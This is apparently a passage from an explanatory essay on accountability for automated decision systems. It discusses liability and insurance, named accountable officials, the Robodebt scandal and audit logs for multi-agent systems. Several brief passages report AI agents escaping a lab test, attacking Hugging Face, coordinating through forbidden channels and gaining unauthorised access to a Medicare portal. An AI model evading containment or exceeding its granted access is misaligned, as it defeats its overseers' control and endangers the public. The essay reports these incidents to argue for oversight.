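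Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The main legal doubt is whether the AI Act's research exemption covers a test in which AI agents escape. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The companies may also point out that the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. If the exemption protects them, the Act will cover finished chatbots but not the riskier prototypes that labs keep in-house.

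### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Because strict liability doesn't depend on fault, the person harmed wouldn't need to find out what a reasonable developer would have done. The company would have a reason to look for flaws that no rule mentions, since it would have to pay for the harm they caused. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is already claiming strict liability in a suit over ChatGPT, along with negligence and other claims. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

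Critics object that strict liability deters useful systems. This can happen if the law is harsher on software than on the people it replaces. Suppose again that the ambulance triage program makes about 100 errors a year and human call handlers would make 250, with compensation averaging £20,000 per error. If the service is strictly liable for the program, it pays £2 million a year. If patients must prove carelessness to be compensated for a call handler's error, and a fifth of them succeed, it pays £1 million. The service would therefore save £1 million a year in compensation by keeping human call handlers, even though they make 150 more errors.

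Applying the same liability rule to the program and the call handlers would remove the problem. Under strict liability, the program would cost the service £2 million and the call handlers £5 million, so the service would choose the program, which is safer. But a public service that has to compensate everyone it harms has less to spend on ambulances, which is a drawback even when the rule is fair.

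The United States faced a related problem with vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a programme that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault. A tax on each dose funds the programme, at 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. It has helped keep vaccines available. But careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, so the tax itself gives them no reason to be more careful.

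Compulsory insurance could encourage hospitals to test their software and keep good logs, because insurers can charge less to those that do. It also protects patients if the company that harmed them has no money. AI is difficult to insure, though, because many organisations use the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs $10 million. If they use different programs and the faults are unrelated, an insurer covering them all will pay $40 million or less in more than 99% of years. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but far fewer insurers could survive a $1 billion loss than a $40 million one. Governments would probably have to cap the cover or share the largest losses, as some do for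 nuclear accidents.

Strict liability and insurance are both open to the objection that paying for harm does not explain how it happened. A court deciding a negligence claim must examine what the defendant knew and did, but a strict liability claim can succeed without that inquiry. Insurance makes it even easier to pay without giving an explanation. An insurer that settles with a patient may never learn why the software failed, and the next hospital to buy it will learn nothing about the failure.

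For AI agents, METR has proposed a process that doesn't depend on anyone suing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. The investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training produced it.

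Health authorities could combine insurance with a duty to explain. The insurer would pay the patient promptly, without waiting for anyone to establish fault, and the operator would then have to give a regulator its logs and an explanation. An operator that refused could lose its cover and have to repay the insurer.

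## How institutions can keep a named person answerable

A company can compensate a patient and give a regulator its logs without any individual having to answer for what its software did. The managers who could change the software may then have little reason to do so. Six things make a decision-maker answerable in practice:

- A document that patients and forums can consult names one person.
- That person can set the system's target and stop the system.
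- They receive information about its effects, including on people it passes over.
- They have to report on those effects at fixed times, and not only after a complaint.
- A forum they don't control can question and judge them.
- They can personally lose something, such as their job, their licence or money.

An organisation that has all six in place but spreads them over different people can still have nobody answerable. An analyst might see hospital admissions rise, a contractor might control the target, and a director might sign the annual report without knowing about either, so each could truthfully say that the rest was someone else's job.

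### Assigning the roles in the nursing service

The nursing service whose scheduler maximised visits per hour would need three people to answer for different decisions, besides the nurses themselves.

| Person | Answers for | Needs the power to | Needs to see | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Choosing visits per hour | Change the measure and stop the scheduler | Admissions by district | The health authority's board, in public |
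| Software manager | Letting the software close files | Limit what the software may do | Every closed file, with the reason | The director, and a regulator after an incident |
| Head of outcomes | Noticing patients who get no visits | Suspend the scheduler without the director's consent | A patient register the scheduler cannot alter | The board and the public auditor |
| Nurse | The care she gives on a visit | Add a patient to her list | Her patients' records | Her professional regulator |

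The head of outcomes should not report to the director or earn a bonus from the savings, because the job may involve telling the board that the director chose badly.

The reporting interval also affects how much harm occurs. The scheduler prevented four fewer admissions a month than an even split of the nurses' time. If the director reports once a year, there could be 48 extra admissions before the board has any figures to question, compared with 12 if the director reports quarterly.

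The board could dismiss a director who saw the admissions rise and kept the target. It shouldn't dismiss one who tested the measure, watched the figures and stopped the scheduler when they got worse, because that would give the next director a reason not to check the figures.

Ige and Fakuade, one of whom works at Chicago's health department, suggest something similar for public health agencies. Their framework includes questions about who can suspend a system and whether an accountable executive has formally approved it, its risk controls and the conditions for using it. These questions cover the first three items on the list fairly well. But the framework doesn't specify which outside body the executive answers to, or what happens if the executive's answers are inadequate.

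### Five designs compared

Governments and regulators have already tried several ways of naming someone. The five below differ most in what can happen to that person.

| Design | Who is named | Can they stop the system? | Who can question them? | What can they lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The senior official in charge of the programme | Usually | The Treasury Board | Ordinary staff discipline applies |
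| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | They can enforce or waive safeguards | The White House budget office and Congress | Nothing specific |
| Australia's policy on AI in government | An accountable official in each agency | Not necessarily | Parliament | Nothing specific |
| Clinical safety officers in England's NHS | A registered clinician | They can refuse to sign | Their professional regulator | Their licence to practise |
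| Britain's Senior Managers Regime in finance | An executive for each area of the business | Yes, in their own area | Two financial regulators | Money, or the right to work in the job |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a system goes live, the responsible official must complete a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels, based on how much harm it could do, and publish the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. At the highest level, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must also approve the system. The directive covers little of Canadian health care, which the provinces mostly run.

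The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing and monitoring these systems and offering people a way to appeal, and they must stop using any system that falls short. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing but must report the waiver to the budget office. A White House fact sheet describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the officials who can waive safeguards are also expected to promote the technology.

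Under Australia's policy, which began in September 2024, the accountable official answers for whether the agency follows the policy, not necessarily for what any particular system does. A second version, from December 2025, improves on this by adding a named owner for each significant use of AI. However, according to Healthed, the health department insists that its aged care assessment tool is not AI. If that is right, the tool may not need a named owner.

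In England, two NHS standards require both the maker of clinical software and the organisation that installs it to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer, a clinician, signs a written case that the software is acceptably safe, and can face a professional regulator for signing carelessly. But managers normally choose what to buy and what to aim for, so the officer may bear the risk without having authority over those decisions. Oskrochi and colleagues surveyed NHS organisations through freedom of information requests and reported in 2025 that most of the digital tools in use lacked full documentation under the standards.

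The Senior Managers Regime comes closest to meeting all six conditions. Britain introduced it for banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that an "accountability firewall" had protected executives before the 2008 financial crisis. It now covers insurers too, including those that sell health cover. The firm gives the regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps.

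One case under the regime resembles buying AI from a vendor. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the bank properly supervised the supplier. An insurance executive who bought an AI claims agent without asking how the developer had tested it would be in a similar position.

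The evidence that the regime has changed conduct is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey could not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. Fines on individuals have been rare. Executives probably keep better records of who is in charge of what, but it is unclear whether customers suffer less harm.

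### Outside forums

A named person inside an organisation still needs someone outside to answer to. Ombudsmen are often the easiest for patients to reach, because complaining is free and the ombudsman investigates. But they usually can't impose a decision, as the Australian Ombudsman's report on the aged care tool showed.

Another of the Australian Ombudsman's investigations shows that even a legal duty on a specific official may not be enough. Its August 2025 report concerned computer systems that cancelled job seekers' benefits. According to Austaxpolicy, the Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful because the agencies had not updated their systems when the law changed. It also found that the agencies' quality checks missed the problem, and that they took a long time to pause all cancellations after discovering it. The law also required the head of the employment department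 to set up a framework of digital protections. The Ombudsman found that this had not happened, but had no power to penalise anyone for the breach.

Public auditors don't have to wait for a complaint and can examine a whole programme. An auditor with an independent patient register could have found the 200 villagers whose files the nursing scheduler closed. Auditors can also have stronger powers to get information. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended giving Australia's Ombudsman an information-gathering power that the Auditor-General already had.

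A public register of algorithms lets people find out that software was involved in a decision. Without one, they may not know there is anything to challenge. Its usefulness depends on what agencies choose to put in it. Australia's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that only four disclosed that they did so. Nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none had published a policy on its use.

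Incident reporting is meant to reveal faults before anyone is badly hurt. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the government announced that it would require developers of the most advanced AI to report incidents quickly and have their models independently evaluated. It expects to legislate in early 2027 and to create a regulator, but has not yet specified the penalties. *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that a rapid review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Companies can report only the incidents they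 notice, so a company that monitored its agents poorly would have less to report.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body can compel people to give evidence about failures in patient care, but it doesn't assign blame and mostly keeps what they say confidential. If a software manager admits to such a body that she ignored a warning about closed files, she may help other services avoid the same mistake. But she faces no consequences if nobody else investigates, so a health authority would need a separate forum to judge her conduct from other evidence.

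Developers of AI models need an outside check too. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit may catch poor testing but could easily miss a single incident at one hospital.

### Records of what AI agents did

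Each of these forums needs to know what happened, which is difficult to establish when several AI agents work together. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best methods for reading agents' logs identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of failures, and the exact step in only 14.2%. Ordinary logs are also weak legal evidence, because programmers designed them for finding bugs and they don't prove who wrote an entry or whether someone has deleted one.

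In Du and Chen's system, every agent and human supervisor digitally signs each message and lists the earlier messages that led to it. At intervals, the system computes a short code from all recent messages, and the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator each keep a copy. If anyone later alters a message, the messages no longer match the code. When harm occurs, the software first discards commands that never took effect. It then reruns the events, leaving out each remaining command in turn or several at once, to see whether the harm would still have happened.

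Suppose two agents at an insurer each order the closure of the same appeal, and either order would have been enough. A third agent sends the same order after the file is closed. A supervisor was supposed to halt all closures once complaints reached a certain number, but did not. Only removing both of the first two orders would have kept the file open, so each of those agents gets a responsibility score of ½. The third gets 0. The supervisor could have prevented the closure alone and gets 1. These scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they avoid the problem in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, where everyone's shares had to add up to 100%.

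A high score alone does not make anyone culpable, because the system also checks whether the person or agent had a duty and broke it. It considers a failure to order a halt only if somebody was required to order one. If the insurer had never recorded the supervisor's duty, the supervisor's failure to act would not appear in the analysis. The technical record therefore works only if institutions name people and write down their duties.

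The method has limits that matter for health care. It assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, but OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack through messages they were not supposed to be able to exchange. It can rerun events exactly only if the models are fixed, so it can give only a statistical estimate for commercial models that run on a developer's servers. Du and Chen tested it on school mathematics problems and on scenarios based on robot accidents. They intend its results as evidence to inform human judgement.

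The record may also leave out the most important person, the director who chose visits per hour as the target, because the director sent no message on the day a villager went without a visit. An authority therefore needs a second, simpler record of who approved the target, what evidence they had and what they changed later. Ige and Fakuade recommend recording such approvals and changes, which needs no new technology.

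### How Robodebt removed the human checks

Robodebt is a hard test for the idea of a named person, because the officials in charge were identifiable, had authority and received ample warning. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. It relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight.

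Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, reporting everything correctly. Averaging makes it look as if the student earned A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,600, although the student owes nothing.

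Officials had long compared tax and welfare records, but they had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the government fully automated this process, aiming to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the system issued debts based on incorrect data "with no review", and recipients could not see how it had calculated the debts.

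The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that removing people had been "a key factor in the harm". However, people alone would not have prevented it, because a clerk told to apply an unlawful formula would also have produced unlawful debts, although more slowly. According to BTW Media, the first phase in 2015 was more manual and could already use averaged income. Officials had also been advised during planning that the method needed a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead without one.

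Most of the six conditions were met on paper. The department had a head with the authority to stop the scheme, and complaints, public criticism and legal doubts provided information about its effects. But reporting to the outside forum failed. Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. In 2019 the head of the department told the Ombudsman that its legal position was "not uncertain". The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after a court challenge by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

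### Who faced consequences

Two later inquiries examined individuals. The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) looked at whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people for corruption. The table draws on APSC's *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner* from September 2024, NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, and SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

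| Person | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell, former department head | 12 breaches of the code, including failing to seek legal advice | No sanction possible |
| Renée Leon, her successor | 13 breaches, including misrepresenting the legal position to the Ombudsman | No sanction possible |
| Ten other officials, not named | 72 breaches | Reprimands, fines or demotions recommended for the four still employed, one of whom retired first |
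| Mark Withnell, former official | Serious corrupt conduct: misled another department in 2015 | No referral for prosecution |
| Serena Wilson, former official | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No referral for prosecution |
| Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister | No corrupt conduct | None |

Leaving the job was the best protection, because the APSC could not punish anyone who had already left. For five years, however, former staff must disclose a finding if they seek government work and are asked about it. Some former department heads argued that the APSC had no power to investigate them, and Parliament changed the law in August 2024 to settle the question. The public findings against Campbell and Leon presumably still did some damage to their reputations.

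The NACC at first declined to investigate the robodebt referrals. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) quotes the NACC as saying that an inquiry "would not add value in the public interest". The NACC reversed that decision in February 2025, following an independent reconsideration. It published its findings in March 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began.

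The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings. The NACC could get a fuller account partly because people risked less by answering. Patient safety investigators deliberately make the same trade-off, accepting limits on how answers can be used against people in exchange for fuller accounts.

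Taxpayers bore the financial cost. BTW Media reports a first settlement fund of A$112 million, including legal costs, and a second settlement, which a court approved in June 2026, with A$475 million in compensation. In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, the welfare organisation ACOSS complained that no individual had been properly held to account. The corruption findings came later and imposed no penalty.

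### Which recommendations the government carried out

Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek say in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the Royal Commission's formal recommendations. Several changes address the failures in the table. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) records that proposals to Cabinet must now state whether they need new legislation. The NACC made no recommendations of its own because it thought the changes to budgeting and to dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption.

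The two recommendations about automation itself, for a consistent legal framework and an audit body, have made less progress. The government described both as "ongoing" in November 2024, and BTW Media reports that the work was still unfinished in March 2026. In July the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework. By then it had proposed a law that would let computers make discretionary decisions in the national disability scheme, according to iTnews.

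Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to carry out both recommendations. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require that people oversee high-risk decisions and can override them, and would give everyone affected a right to a quick review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as still before parliament. Australia has made it harder for officials to mislead Cabinet or the Ombudsman, but still lacks a general rule on who must answer for an automated system.

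### Scapegoats, caution and ministers

A named person can become a scapegoat, especially if the organisation picks someone junior. A clinical safety officer who signs for software that she can't stop risks becoming the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. A forum can guard against this by accepting only a nominee who can change the target and suspend the system. It can also penalise both the organisation and the individual, as British regulators did with TSB, so that the organisation gains little by blaming one manager. The requirement to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps also gives careful managers some protection, even if the system fails.

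Officials might also avoid useful tools out of fear. Suppose a new scheduler would lead to 20 avoidable admissions a month, while the nurses' old rota leads to 30. If the board questions the director only about admissions caused by software, she has a personal reason to keep the rota. The board should instead make her report on avoidable admissions whichever method she uses. The Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, had the same worry after Robodebt. He wrote in the APSC's statement that Robodebt should not freeze innovation, and that nobody had breached the code "because they had an idea". The breaches concerned what people did later, such as ignoring legal doubts. Officials who understand that distinction should be less afraid, though it is unclear how many believe it.

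The objection that ministers escape accountability is harder to answer. Morrison proposed Robodebt as a budget measure, but SBS reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* objects that no minister has been held accountable. The Greens are political opponents of both the government that ran the scheme and the one that replaced it, but the table supports them on this point. It may still have been fair to clear Morrison of corruption, since someone who was misled is less to blame. But a minister can be answerable for failing to ask whether a scheme expected to save so much money was legal.

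Voters and parliaments can remove ministers, but they need to know what a minister decided and on what advice. The Royal Commission wanted Australia to stop treating the label "Cabinet document" as enough reason for secrecy. It said so in a closing observation, which the government rejected, according to BTW Media.

Canada requires a committee of ministers to approve the riskiest systems, which suggests a partial remedy. A rule could require a health minister to sign a public document stating the system's target, the expected savings, whether staff can override the system and whether the law allows it. The document would not reveal Cabinet's discussions, but a parliamentary committee would know which minister to summon and what that minister had approved.
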